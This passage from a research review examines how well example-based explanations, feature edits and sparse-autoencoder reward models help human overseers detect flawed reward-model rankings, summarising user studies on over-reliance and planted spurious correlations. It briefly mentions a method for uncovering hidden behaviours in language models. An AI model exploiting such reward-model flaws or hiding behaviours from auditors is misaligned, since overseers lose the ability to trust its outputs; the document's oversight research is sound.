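The method can also choose which examples to show. It ranks the attributes by how much they affect the scores in each comparison, then picks the comparison whose ranking is closest to the model's overall pattern. The chosen comparison is like a prototype, but it is typical of the attributes the model responds to rather than of a region of embedding space. Jiang and colleagues evaluated their explanations with automatic measures and by reading examples themselves, so it is unclear whether auditors would find more flaws with them.

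### Adding a feature and taking it away

The most direct test appears in *RewardExplainer*, published in September 2026. It introduces a language model that reads two answers to the same prompt and a reward model's ranking of them, then proposes features that might explain the difference, such as "presents the solution in steps". A second language model adds the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The feature passes if adding it raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

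One published example uses the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0. An answer with worked steps scored 4.8, and an answer that gave only a result scored 2.4. Both were wrong, since v is −1. Adding a step-by-step explanation to the lower-scoring answer raised its score by 1.3, and removing the steps from the other answer lowered its score by 3.6. The reward model was evidently giving credit for visible working, even in a wrong solution. Someone shown the worked answer as a prototype might have assumed that the model was rewarding correct mathematics.

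The researchers also used these tests to train the explainer. They first trained it to imitate descriptions written by GPT-4o. It then proposed several features for each pair of answers, and they trained it further to propose more of the kinds of features that had passed in both directions. In the final evaluation, it proposed three features for each of 300 new pairs. The table gives the share of these features that passed in both directions, using the best of three versions of the explainer for each reward model.

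| Reward model | Attributes from Jiang and colleagues' list | Features proposed by GPT-4o | Features proposed by RewardExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21.1% | 35.6% | 48.4% |
| Skywork (1.7 billion parameters) | 23.1% | 35.0% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral | 19.2% | 38.1% | 45.3% |

Training helped, but more than half of the proposed features still failed the test. The trained explainer can propose features without editing anything, but an auditor who relied on them without testing them would often be misled. The test is also easy to pass, because the score only has to move in the right direction by any amount.

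The comparison is somewhat unfair to Jiang and colleagues' method, which edits answers along all 15 attributes and then observes which ones matter. Here, GPT-4o picked three attributes for each pair beforehand. Still, broad attributes like "clarity" are harder to act on than a specific feature like "restates the equation before solving it".

The researchers then used the explainer to improve the reward models. They identified six suspicious patterns, including padding and needlessly polished wording, from 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral. They added such patterns to rejected answers and trained the reward model to keep scoring the better answer higher. Its accuracy on a test of resistance to superficial tricks rose from 70.2 to 78.7 percent. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2 percent, so most of the improvement may have come from the extra training. Language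 models did all the editing and judged the explanations' quality, and no human auditors took part.

### Edits that change too much

These tests assume that an edit changes only one thing, which is hard to achieve with text. In another example from *RewardExplainer*, the prompt was "Why can cattle fly?", and the low-scoring answer contradicted itself about whether they can. To test whether the reward model favours direct answers, the editing model added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the beginning. The score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. But the edit also stated the truth clearly, so the increase could have come from directness or correctness.

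A similar problem affected a test of whether a reward model favours answers that ask the user which kind of wave they mean. To add this question to one answer, the editing model replaced an irrelevant question about waves on the moon, and the score rose by 2.5. To remove it from the other answer, the model only had to delete the last sentence, and the score fell by 0.3. The feature passed the test in both directions, although the deletion, which was the cleaner edit, had a much smaller effect.

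The researchers tried to limit such side effects by having a language model mark the relevant passage before editing it. Two language models rated the quality of the edits above 9 out of 10 on average. Those ratings may be too generous, since the side effects are easy to spot in the published examples.

*RATE* deals with this problem by rewriting answers twice. Suppose a long answer with spelling mistakes scores 3. A language model shortens it, which lowers the score by 1, but also corrects the spelling, which raises it by 0.5. The short version scores 2.5, so the effect of length appears to be only 0.5. If the language model then lengthens the short version, the result has correct spelling and scores 3.5. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives the correct effect of length, 1. This works if the second rewrite introduces no new side effects.

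Even a precise edit may produce an answer that no chatbot would write, such as a careful medical explanation with one absurd error in the middle. Reward models learn from answers that people or chatbots wrote, so their scores for strange texts may be a poor guide to how they score ordinary ones. Prototypes and criticisms taken from real examples don't have this problem. Ideally, an auditor would confirm the result of an edit with pairs of real answers that differ in the same way, although close matches may be hard to find.

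### Naming features instead of showing cases

SARM, the reward model that Zhang, Shi and colleagues built with a sparse autoencoder, is meant to identify the relevant features without examples or edits. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to describe an embedding with a small selection from a large set of features. SARM computes the score from these features:

score = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M

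Here z is how active a feature is in the answer, and w is a learned weight. The largest version has 65,536 features, at most 192 of which are active for any answer. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models pick the better answer. An ordinary reward model from Skywork with almost twice as many parameters scored 71.8.

GPT-4o names each feature by reading passages that activate it, so the names also depend on examples and can be wrong for the same reason that prototypes can mislead. For instance, GPT-4o described a feature with a positive weight as being about communication, privacy and ethical considerations. Of the three activating passages that Zhang and colleagues print, one advises against requesting sensitive information by email and another suggests discussing equality, but the third is a routine closing line that invites further questions. The feature may represent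 a polite, helpful tone as much as ethics.

Changing a feature's weight provides a partial test of what the feature represents. Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of a feature related to safety, and scores rose for the preferred answers to safety prompts but hardly changed for other answers. This confirms that the feature is mostly active in the preferred answers to safety prompts, but an auditor would still need contrast pairs to find out which of their shared properties it represents.

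### Where the hypotheses come from

Defenders of prototypes can reply that a contrast tests only a hypothesis already proposed, while examples might suggest a new one. Jiang and colleagues took some of their 15 attributes from earlier research and got others by prompting language models. If a reward model favours something outside those 15, their method may never test it. Hoffmann and colleagues could show that bird classifiers relied on JPEG compression because they had introduced the compression themselves.

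*RewardExplainer* partly supports this defence. It also objects to fixed lists of attributes, and its explainer forms hypotheses by comparing real answers. But the explainer looks only for features that are more pronounced in the higher-scoring answer, so it is unlikely to propose length when both answers are long. A set of high-scoring prototypes that were all long might draw an auditor's attention to length, provided the auditor knew how long ordinary answers were.

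The best evidence for combining examples with tests comes from medicine. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) reports a study of 14 physicians who examined a neural network that sorts heartbeats into one normal and three abnormal types. For each heartbeat, the physicians saw the training examples with the closest embeddings, along with their types. They could also edit the heartbeat in medically meaningful ways and see how the prediction changed.

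The researchers compared this with a display of which parts of the heartbeat had most influenced the network's prediction. With that display, physicians often talked themselves into accepting wrong predictions. Some abandoned their own first judgement and looked for details that would justify the network's prediction. With the training examples, physicians could better tell whether a heartbeat was truly ambiguous or the network had failed to learn the relevant distinction. They then used the editor to test their ideas about how the network worked, which is the division of labour that defenders of prototypes have in mind.

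The study relied on watching physicians and listening to them think aloud. The physicians had the examples and the editor at the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. They also knew which changes to a heartbeat should matter. Someone auditing a reward model knows less about which changes should matter, because a long answer can change in far more ways than a heartbeat, and people often disagree about which changes make it better.

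## Do people reject wrong outputs more often when shown examples?

Over-reliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. A reward model is wrong when it gives the worse of two answers the higher score. No published experiment appears to test whether examples help overseers reject these wrong rankings. The existing evidence conflicts, and it comes from people who judged a model's answers about birds, handwritten digits, heartbeats, incomes and exam problems.

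### HIVE

The most thorough test of prototypes is *HIVE*, an evaluation method that Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) used in 19 studies with 50 online participants each. They compared two prototype methods, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, with GradCAM and BagNet, which produce heat maps of the regions that mattered to the network. ProtoTree checks a photograph for one prototype at a time, and each result determines which prototype it looks for next, until it arrives at a species.

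In the agreement task, participants saw ten bird photographs, each with one explanation of the network's prediction. Half of the predictions were wrong. The researchers hid the species names so that people had to use the explanation rather than their knowledge of birds. Participants rated their confidence in each prediction on a four-point scale, and either of the top two ratings counted as accepting it.

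| Method | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |

People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. ProtoPNet did best on this measure, but its four-point lead over BagNet could easily be due to chance, because participants differed widely (the standard deviation for ProtoPNet was 36 percentage points). Each method also explained a different network, and some networks' mistakes may have been easier to spot.

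HIVE had no group that saw predictions without explanations. With the species names hidden, such a group would have had nothing to judge. The results therefore show how many errors people accept when shown prototypes, but not whether the prototypes changed that number.

In the distinction task, participants saw four explanations of the same photograph, each for a different species, and picked the one they thought was correct. Random guessing would be correct 25 percent of the time. Participants chose correctly 54.5 percent of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8 percent with ProtoTree, compared with 71.2 percent for GradCAM and 45.6 percent for BagNet.

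These figures cover only photographs that the networks had classified correctly. When the network was wrong, the success rate with heat maps fell to 26.4 percent for GradCAM and 32.0 percent for BagNet. Kim and colleagues did not test the prototype methods on misclassified photographs, so it is unclear whether prototypes would have helped people find the right species after a mistake. They also simplified ProtoTree, because its 511 decision points overwhelmed people in pilot studies. Participants made only the last two decisions themselves.

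### Willingness to accept and ability to tell

A person can accept many wrong predictions for two reasons. They may be unable to tell right predictions from wrong ones, or they may simply be inclined to say yes. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates the two. It assumes that each explanation leaves a person more or less convinced, and that the person accepts a prediction when their conviction passes some threshold. Right predictions tend to be more convincing than wrong ones. If conviction follows a bell curve of the same width in both cases, the distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, is

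d′ = z(share of right predictions accepted) − z(share of wrong predictions accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. For example, z is 0 for 50 percent and about 1 for 84 percent. A more trusting person has a lower threshold and accepts more predictions, both right and wrong, but d′ stays the same. If d′ is 0, the person can't tell right predictions from wrong ones.

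The averages in the table give 0.62 − 0.09 = 0.53 for ProtoPNet and 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15 for GradCAM. People accepted right predictions about equally often with the two methods, but they were clearly better at telling right from wrong with ProtoPNet. Still, 0.53 is low, because someone with that ability and a neutral threshold would judge only about 60 percent of predictions correctly when half of them are wrong. These values are rough because they come from group averages that mix trusting and suspicious people.

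BagNet, a heat-map method, had a d′ of 0.50, about the same as ProtoPNet's. ProtoTree, the other prototype method, had the lowest d′, at 0.09. Using prototypes therefore does not by itself seem to make errors easier to detect.

A variant described in the supplementary material for *HIVE* comes closer to isolating the effect of examples. Some participants saw a heat map together with three photographs of the predicted species. With GradCAM, they accepted 83.2 percent of right predictions and 63.2 percent of wrong ones, which raises d′ from 0.15 to 0.62. With BagNet, d′ rose from 0.50 to 0.84. Most of the improvement came from accepting more right predictions, by 8 to 11 points, while acceptance of wrong ones fell by only 2 to 4 points. Examples evidently helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones without making them reject many more errors. This may also be weak evidence about examples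 as explanations, because the species names were hidden and participants without the photographs didn't know what the predicted species looked like.

### Acceptance when errors are rare

Half of the predictions in the agreement task were wrong. In most real uses, errors are rarer, and a person's verdict then carries less information. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are right, and an overseer accepts right and wrong ones at the rates measured for ProtoPNet. The overseer accepts 659 right outputs and 54 wrong ones. The chance that an accepted output is right is

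659 / (659 + 54) ≈ 92.5%

Before review, 10 percent of the outputs are wrong. The overseer rejects 241 right outputs and 46 wrong ones, so a rejected output has a 16 percent chance of being wrong. A team that rechecked every rejection would go through 287 outputs to find 46 errors, and it would miss the other 54. This calculation assumes that people behave the same way when errors are rare, but they might become less watchful.

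HIVE's participants valued explanations more highly than this would justify. They said a model without explanations would have to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for them to use it on a low-risk task, and 10.9 points more accurate on a high-risk one. On average, they rated their understanding of the explained model just below "good". The ratings dropped slightly after they learned their scores, and several people said they had expected to do better.

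### People's similarity and the network's

Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar each prototype was to the region it matched, from 1 (not similar) to 4 (similar). For ProtoTree, these ratings were almost unrelated to the network's similarity scores (correlation 0.06), which is direct evidence of perceptual mismatch.

ProtoPNet's results are harder to interpret. The rank correlations were −0.25 in the distinction task and −0.52 in the agreement task. A negative correlation must have meant that people and the network agreed, because the researchers report no significant negative correlation and treat its absence as a sign of a gap between the two. That scoring would make sense if the researchers numbered the network's matches from the closest, starting at 1, while people gave their highest ratings to the closest matches.

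The reported p-values, 0.49 and 0.12, are consistent with a calculation using only ten data points, presumably one for each position in a ranking of a species' ten prototypes. With so few points, a rank correlation is statistically significant only if its magnitude is at least about 0.65. The correlation of −0.52 could therefore reflect moderate agreement that the test was too small to confirm. HIVE gives good evidence of a mismatch for ProtoTree, but its result for ProtoPNet is inconclusive.

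Participants used the similarity they saw to decide whether to accept a prediction. In the agreement task with ProtoPNet, they gave prototypes an average similarity rating of 2.9 when they accepted the prediction and 2.0 when they rejected it. Where the similarity they saw differed from the similarity the network computed, they were judging a resemblance that had played no part in the prediction.

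### Neighbours that make errors look reasonable

A second group of experiments used nearest neighbours instead of prototypes. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports two experiments in which 349 people in total judged a network's readings of handwritten digits. People who saw similar training digits rated the network's mistakes as more correct than people who saw none did. People trusted the network less when it misread more than 4 percent of the digits.

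*Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of such studies with the same kind of explanation. The examples changed only how people perceived errors, and did not raise trust in the network or affect ratings of its correct readings. According to a summary in a later paper by two members of the team, participants still recognized the mistakes as mistakes. This is a milder effect than strict over-reliance, in which people would have accepted the wrong labels.

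Examples had little chance to help with this task, because anyone who can read numbers can see without an explanation that the network has called a 6 a 0. Similar digits can make the error seem more excusable by showing that other people's zeros look much like this 6. A developer may find that useful, but it might make an auditor too lenient when deciding how serious a fault is, especially if every error comes with similar examples.

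Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, repeated the task with 96 English speakers, who judged both familiar digits and numerals from Kannada, a southern Indian script they could not read. Participants saw a standard form of each numeral beforehand, and every item came with three similar training examples. They had more trouble telling right readings from wrong ones in Kannada, and they took longer. Everyone saw examples, so the study can't show whether these helped, but they didn't make up for the missing knowledge. An auditor who checks scores for medical or legal answers without training in those fields would be in a similar position.

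*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) provides the clearest comparison between examples and no explanation. Its 274 participants identified the birds in 12 photographs, using reference pictures of the species. They answered, saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. The suggestion was wrong for five of the 12 photographs. One group saw only the suggestion. The other groups also saw either highlighting of the influential pixels, the two most similar training photographs, or those photographs with highlighting.

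| What participants saw with the suggestion | Changed a wrong answer to a correct suggestion | Kept a correct answer against a wrong suggestion | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Highlighted pixels | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Similar photographs | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Similar photographs with highlighting | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

People who saw similar photographs followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. These effects cancelled out, so accuracy rose about as much between first and final answers with similar photographs (7.3 points) as with the suggestion alone (7.2 points). In signal detection terms, the examples mostly lowered people's threshold for accepting advice. The increase in harmful changes of mind is statistically significant when Casolin and colleagues combine the two groups that saw similar photographs.

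In a second part, participants tried to guess the AI's suggestion from the explanation alone. When the suggestion was wrong and both similar photographs showed the species it named, people who had examples guessed it 33.6 points more often than people who had highlighting. Yet in the first part, examples had made people worse at rejecting the AI's wrong suggestions. This supports the doubts that Davoodi and colleagues' tests raised about using such guesses to measure understanding.

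Nearest neighbours may be most convincing when a network is wrong, because networks tend to confuse things that look alike. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) lists the mistakes that people most often failed to reject. When a nearest-neighbour classifier mistook California gulls for western gulls, 21 users failed to reject the prediction. The most similar photographs of western gulls look very much like a California gull, so a person who compares them sees little reason to reject the label. A chatbot's wrong answer can likewise resemble a good one except for a single false claim.

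### Neighbours that expose errors

In other experiments, people over-relied on the model less when shown examples. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while judging cases. Half judged from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Everyone judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with a model's prediction and an explanation. The model was wrong in six cases.

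For half the cases, the explanation showed how much each attribute or word had contributed to the prediction. For the rest, it showed the two most similar people in the training data, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each, so participants could see whether the model had made mistakes on similar cases.

| | Alone | With contributions | With similar people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
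| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

The model was right in 62.5 percent of the cases, so people who saw similar cases did better than either they or the model did alone. Much of this gain came from accepting more correct predictions. Across both tasks, participants saw examples in 78 cases where the model was wrong. They had got 38 of these right on their own, and got 34 right with the examples. In the 78 such cases explained by contributions, the number they got right dropped from 31 to 16. Examples avoided most of the damage that the other explanations did, but they did not help people catch more errors than they caught by themselves. The study did not test showing the prediction alone, so it is unclear how much damage that would have done.

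Nearly all of the benefit of examples came from cases where the model had been wrong about both similar people. This happened in 23 of the 78 cases where participants saw examples and the model was wrong, and they gave the right answer in 20 of them. In the other 55, they gave the right answer only 14 times, which was little better than with contributions. Being wrong about both similar people was a reliable sign of an error, since it never occurred in the 130 cases where the model was right.

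These counts are small, and Chen and colleagues describe their statistics as exploratory. Most participants were highly educated and experienced with machine learning, and thinking aloud probably made them study the examples more closely than busy overseers would. Of the 11 people who preferred contributions, seven made better decisions with similar cases.

Physicians also agreed with wrong predictions less often when they saw labelled neighbours. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* reports how often its 14 participants, 11 physicians and three final-year medical students, agreed with the model. They judged 12 heartbeats with each of three displays, and the model's prediction was wrong for four of them. The first display highlighted the influential parts of the heartbeat, the second showed its 50 nearest neighbours with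 their types, and the third added the heartbeat editor.

| Display | Agreed with right predictions | Agreed with wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | 64% | 73% |
| Neighbours | 70% | 48% |
| Neighbours and editor | 67% | 50% |

Physicians shown highlighting agreed with wrong predictions more often than with right ones. With neighbours, d′ was 0.57, close to the value for ProtoPNet. The editor did not improve these rates.

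When physicians did not agree with a wrong prediction, they often said they were unsure and wanted more information about the patient. That is a good response in a clinic or an audit. Seeing neighbours of several types made physicians more likely to respond this way, and they could also decide which neighbours to disregard. One physician overruled a wrong prediction of a normal heartbeat after noticing that the normal neighbours contained a small wave that the new heartbeat lacked.

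Like the study of incomes and professions, this study had no display with the prediction alone. Each participant also saw only four wrong predictions per display, so the percentages are imprecise.

### Why the results differ

The next table shows the main comparisons. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because the last two columns don't measure the same thing in every row. In the first row, they give the share of correct answers that people abandoned after a wrong suggestion. In the income and profession rows, they give the share of final answers that were wrong when the model was wrong.

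| Experiment | True labels on the examples | What the other group or condition saw | Errors without examples | Errors with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casolin and colleagues, birds | No | The suggestion alone | 11% | 21% |
| Kim and colleagues, birds with GradCAM | No | A heat map | 67% | 63% |
| Chen and colleagues, incomes and professions | Yes | Contributions | 79% | 56% |
| The physician study, heartbeats | Yes | Highlighting | 73% | 48% |

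Labels seem to matter most, because a labelled neighbour can contradict the prediction. An unlabelled neighbour can only look similar or dissimilar, and a network's nearest neighbours usually look similar. Chen and colleagues use this to explain why an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin found no such benefit. Wang and Yin showed only training examples that their model had classified correctly, so participants never saw it fail on a similar case.

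Examples also look better when they are compared with a misleading explanation than with no explanation. Both experiments in which examples clearly reduced over-reliance compared them with displays of influential features, which can mislead people. This can't fully account for the results, because in the bird study people kept their correct answers slightly less often with similar photographs than with highlighting.

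Expertise can help people reject wrong outputs, but it can also make them easier to mislead. Physicians knew which differences between heartbeats were important and could use them to discount a neighbour, while participants with no experience of birds could only judge overall resemblance. Casolin and colleagues describe another bird study, by Morrison and colleagues, in which wrong suggestions came with examples that correctly showed the suggested species. Experts were more easily misled than non-experts, perhaps because they could see that the examples were correct.

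Wrong explanations seem to harm less knowledgeable people more. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which deliberately misleading explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at classifying birds. In a similar study of architectural styles, participants given wrong written explanations also did worse when they later did the task alone. An auditor who learns from misleading examples might repeat the mistake in the next audit.

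The best choice of examples depends on whether they are meant to help people predict the AI's answer or notice when it is wrong. Casolin and colleagues called an explanation high-quality if both similar photographs belonged to the suggested species. Such examples help people predict the answer, but when the AI is wrong, they all support the error. A mixed set makes the answer harder to predict but better alerts people to a possible error. Prototypes have a similar problem when a display shows only those of the predicted class, as ProtoPNet's usually does. People can then object only by noticing that the prototypes look unlike the new case, as participants apparently did in the 2026 driving study when they compared ordinary roads with strange ones.

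Finally, the tasks differed in how much people already knew. They could recognise handwritten digits without help, but in the income task the examples showed them what similar people earn, and some participants used this to correct their own judgement as well as the model's. Overseers of reward models would probably face both situations, since some bad answers are obvious and others take an expert to detect.

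### Labels for a reward model's examples

A display for reward models could copy the feature that worked best by showing, for each stored pair, which answer the labeller preferred and which one the reward model scores higher. If the model had ranked several similar pairs wrongly, an overseer would have reason to doubt its latest ranking. XRLHF already computes the margin needed for this, which is negative when the model disagrees with the labeller. Proto-RM's prototypes don't correspond to single answers, so they have no human judgements to compare with the model's.

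This would catch ordinary prediction errors better than misspecified preferences that the labellers share with the model. If the labellers preferred longer answers and the model scored them higher, the labels would make the overseer less likely to notice a fault that the audit should find. A second set of labels from careful experts could solve this problem, at least for the pairs they had time to judge.

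### Arguments for and against an answer

People who audit a reward model have to judge written answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how explanations affect such judgements. The participants were high-school graduates, who saw difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew the basics but mostly could not solve the problems. Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning. Four answers were right and four were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

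The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. The other four also saw either the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments on both sides. A different language model wrote the arguments afterwards.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
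| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only the two-sided arguments truly improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The values of d′, calculated from the acceptance rates, are nearly the same for the full reasoning and the two-sided arguments, and participants in both groups judged 60.4 percent of the answers correctly. The groups differed mainly in how readily they accepted an answer. Compared with people who saw the answer alone, those shown full reasoning accepted more right answers and about as many wrong ones, while those shown two-sided arguments accepted somewhat more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

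The second pattern is better for an audit, where a missed fault usually does more harm than an unnecessary check. But each rate is based on only about 100 judgements. Chance could explain both the fall in the share of wrong answers accepted, from 54.2 to 46.9 percent, and the rise to 58.0 percent with the one-sided argument.

None of these explanations used examples, so any lesson for prototypes is an inference. Showing only the high-scoring answers nearest to a new one resembles the one-sided argument. Adding the nearest low-scoring answers would give the overseer something like the opposing argument. If Proto-RM's prototypes had texts, its two classes could provide both sides for the overseer to compare with the new answer.

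Overseers might not ask for such a display. Participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0 percent of cases, compared with 72.4 percent for the two-sided arguments and 56.5 percent for the full reasoning. But they also accepted the most wrong answers when shown the one-sided argument, which was written by a model that took no part in producing the answers.

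## Do prototypes reveal flaws that nobody suspected?

An auditor who suspects that a reward model favours long answers can lengthen some answers and see whether their scores rise. Finding an unsuspected flaw is harder, because the auditor doesn't yet know what to test. The people who removed the coloured-square prototypes from Donnelly and colleagues' bird classifier knew what they were looking for. No published experiment appears to have asked people to audit a reward model with prototypes, so the evidence on unsuspected flaws comes from related methods.

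Some auditing methods work only for flaws that someone has already thought of. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that fine-tunes a language model on examples of an unwanted behaviour to find out whether the model already has it. Each behaviour needs its own set of examples, and nobody has yet measured how often the method misses a behaviour or detects one that the model doesn't have.

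### What an auditor has to notice

A spurious similarity between an answer and its prototypes can expose a flaw as well as hide one. Suppose a reward model gives extra points to any answer that cites a source, even an invented one. The closest prototypes to an answer with an invented source will probably cite sources too. To discover the flaw, an auditor must happen to look at such an answer, recognize the citations as the reason for the match, and suspect that the model rewards citations even when the sources are invented.

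The first step depends partly on luck. If 5 percent of answers cite a source, an auditor who reads 20 random answers has a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one that does (1 − 0.95²⁰). If only 1 percent do, the chance is 18 percent. Prototypes may have an advantage here over methods that look up training examples for one answer at a time, because an auditor can read the whole list without choosing an answer first, and a feature that strongly affects the scores should appear somewhere in it. The best evidence on the other two steps comes from a study in which people looked at influential training examples.

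### A hospital tag on an X-ray

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted flaws in image classifiers and tested whether explanations would expose them. One classifier sorted X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development. The researchers added a hospital's tag to the training X-rays of children in the pre-puberty stage, and the network learned to treat the tag as a sign of that stage. In other versions, they added vertical stripes or blurred the background. They planted the same three signals in classifiers for knee X-rays and dog breeds.

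To confirm each flaw, they added the signal to images that the network had placed in other categories. They called a network flawed if this moved more than 85 percent of the images into the category associated with the signal, and sound if each signal they added moved fewer than 10 percent.

One of the three kinds of explanation the researchers tested ranks training images by how much each affected the network's result on a given image. When they gave the flawed network a tagged X-ray, more of the top-ranked images had tags than with the sound network. The rankings therefore contained evidence of the flaw, but only for someone who chose a tagged X-ray. For untagged X-rays, a statistical test found no difference between the two networks' rankings. That test compared only how many top-ranked images belonged to the right category, so it could have missed other differences.

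Adebayo and colleagues also warn that this count can give "illusory confidence" in a flawed model. Developers sometimes use it as a measure of quality, because sensible examples for a pre-puberty X-ray should mostly be other pre-puberty X-rays. But in the flawed network's training data, every tagged X-ray belonged to that stage. If the network matches a tagged X-ray to other tagged ones, nearly all of its examples will be in the right category, and it will score higher than the sound network. The researchers did not test whether the measure makes people more confident. It could also overrate a reward model that favours length.

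### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told some of them that the classifier might rely on spurious signals and told the others nothing. Participants saw the predictions either alone or with one kind of explanation. The table gives the median ratings.

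| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The only group that clearly rejected the flawed model had received a warning and seen concept scores. These scores estimate how strongly the network's answer depends on a concept that someone specifies, so they can reveal reliance on a tag only if someone thinks to test for tags.

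With training examples, the median rating was 3 in every condition. Among people who had no warning, the examples lowered the ratings of both the flawed model and the sound model by a point. The examples seem to have made people more hesitant without helping them tell the two models apart.

The table's medians on a five-point scale hide most of the variation between people. Among people who saw only predictions and had a warning, the flawed model got a higher rating than the sound one, probably by chance. The training examples may also not have been very good, because exact influence calculations were too slow and the researchers computed the rankings on a simpler model trained to imitate the network. The outputs of the two had a correlation of 0.87.

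### A reply from a trained detector

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations often do contain information about unknown flaws. They objected that Adebayo and colleagues had used a different measure for each kind of explanation, which makes the results hard to compare. Such measures can also make useless explanations look good. In an artificial test, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on one of them, while perfect heat maps scored 1.000.

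Their own measure, the Explainer Divergence Score, replaces the person with a second network. For each planted signal, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound classifiers to recognize simple computer-generated shapes. They trained the second network on explanations from 70 classifiers of each kind to tell whether an explanation came from a flawed or a sound classifier. They tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 classifiers. The score is the share it gets right, and 50 percent means that it found no usable information in the explanations. The next table shows the scores for explanations that use influential training examples.

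| Planted signal | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Small square in a corner | 88.7% | 67.5% |
| Vertical stripe | 88.1% | 86.7% |
| Noise over the whole image | 79.5% | 70.3% |

Heat maps did somewhat worse on the flat shapes but scored at least 98.7 percent on the three-dimensional ones. The detector also did better than chance on images that lacked the signal and were outside the category associated with it. Its accuracy on these images was 61.5 to 86.0 percent for influential examples.

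That last result is surprising because there is no obvious reason for a flaw to affect the examples chosen for such images. Cardozo and colleagues also built an idealized explainer that chose examples only by their shape and whether they had a stripe. With this explainer, the detector was right 49.6 percent of the time on unrelated images without a stripe, no better than chance. With real explanations, it must have used other traces of the flaw, which a person would probably not know to look for. Cardozo and colleagues agree that people often can't see this information.

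The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Adebayo and colleagues found that people didn't notice the flaws, while Cardozo and colleagues found that a trained network could. Nobody described the flaw to the network, but it learned from 140 classifiers labelled as flawed or not, and all the flawed ones had the flaw it was later tested on. A developer could do the same with reward models by deliberately training many with a bias towards flattery and then training a detector on their explanations. It is an open question whether the detector would also notice a bias that nobody had planted.

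### How one comparison affects a reward model

Flaws in reward models often come from the training comparisons, so an auditor might look for the comparisons responsible. Unlike XRLHF, influence functions estimate how far some result of a model, such as a score, would move if one training example counted slightly more. If f is the result of interest, the influence of training example i on it is

Iᵢ = −∇f · H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ

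Here ∇ℓᵢ describes how the loss on example i changes with each of the model's weights, and H describes how sharply the total loss curves around the trained weights. Multiplying ∇ℓᵢ by the inverse of H converts it into a change in the weights, and ∇f converts that into a change in f.

Suppose a model has one weight, θ, and its training data are the numbers 1, 2 and 6. The loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)², and the total loss is the average of the three. The best θ is their mean, 3. For the number 6, ∇ℓ is 3 − 6 = −3. H is 1, and if f is θ itself, ∇f is also 1. The influence is therefore 3, so adding a small extra weight ε to the loss on 6 raises θ by about 3ε. Deleting the 6 amounts to setting ε to −⅓, so the formula predicts that θ will fall to 2. It actually falls to 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2. The predicted direction is right, but the predicted drop is too small because deleting one of three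 examples is a big change. Deleting one comparison out of thousands is a far smaller change. But the formula also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, which is not true of large neural networks, so the results for reward models are estimates that need testing.

### Finding planted labelling errors

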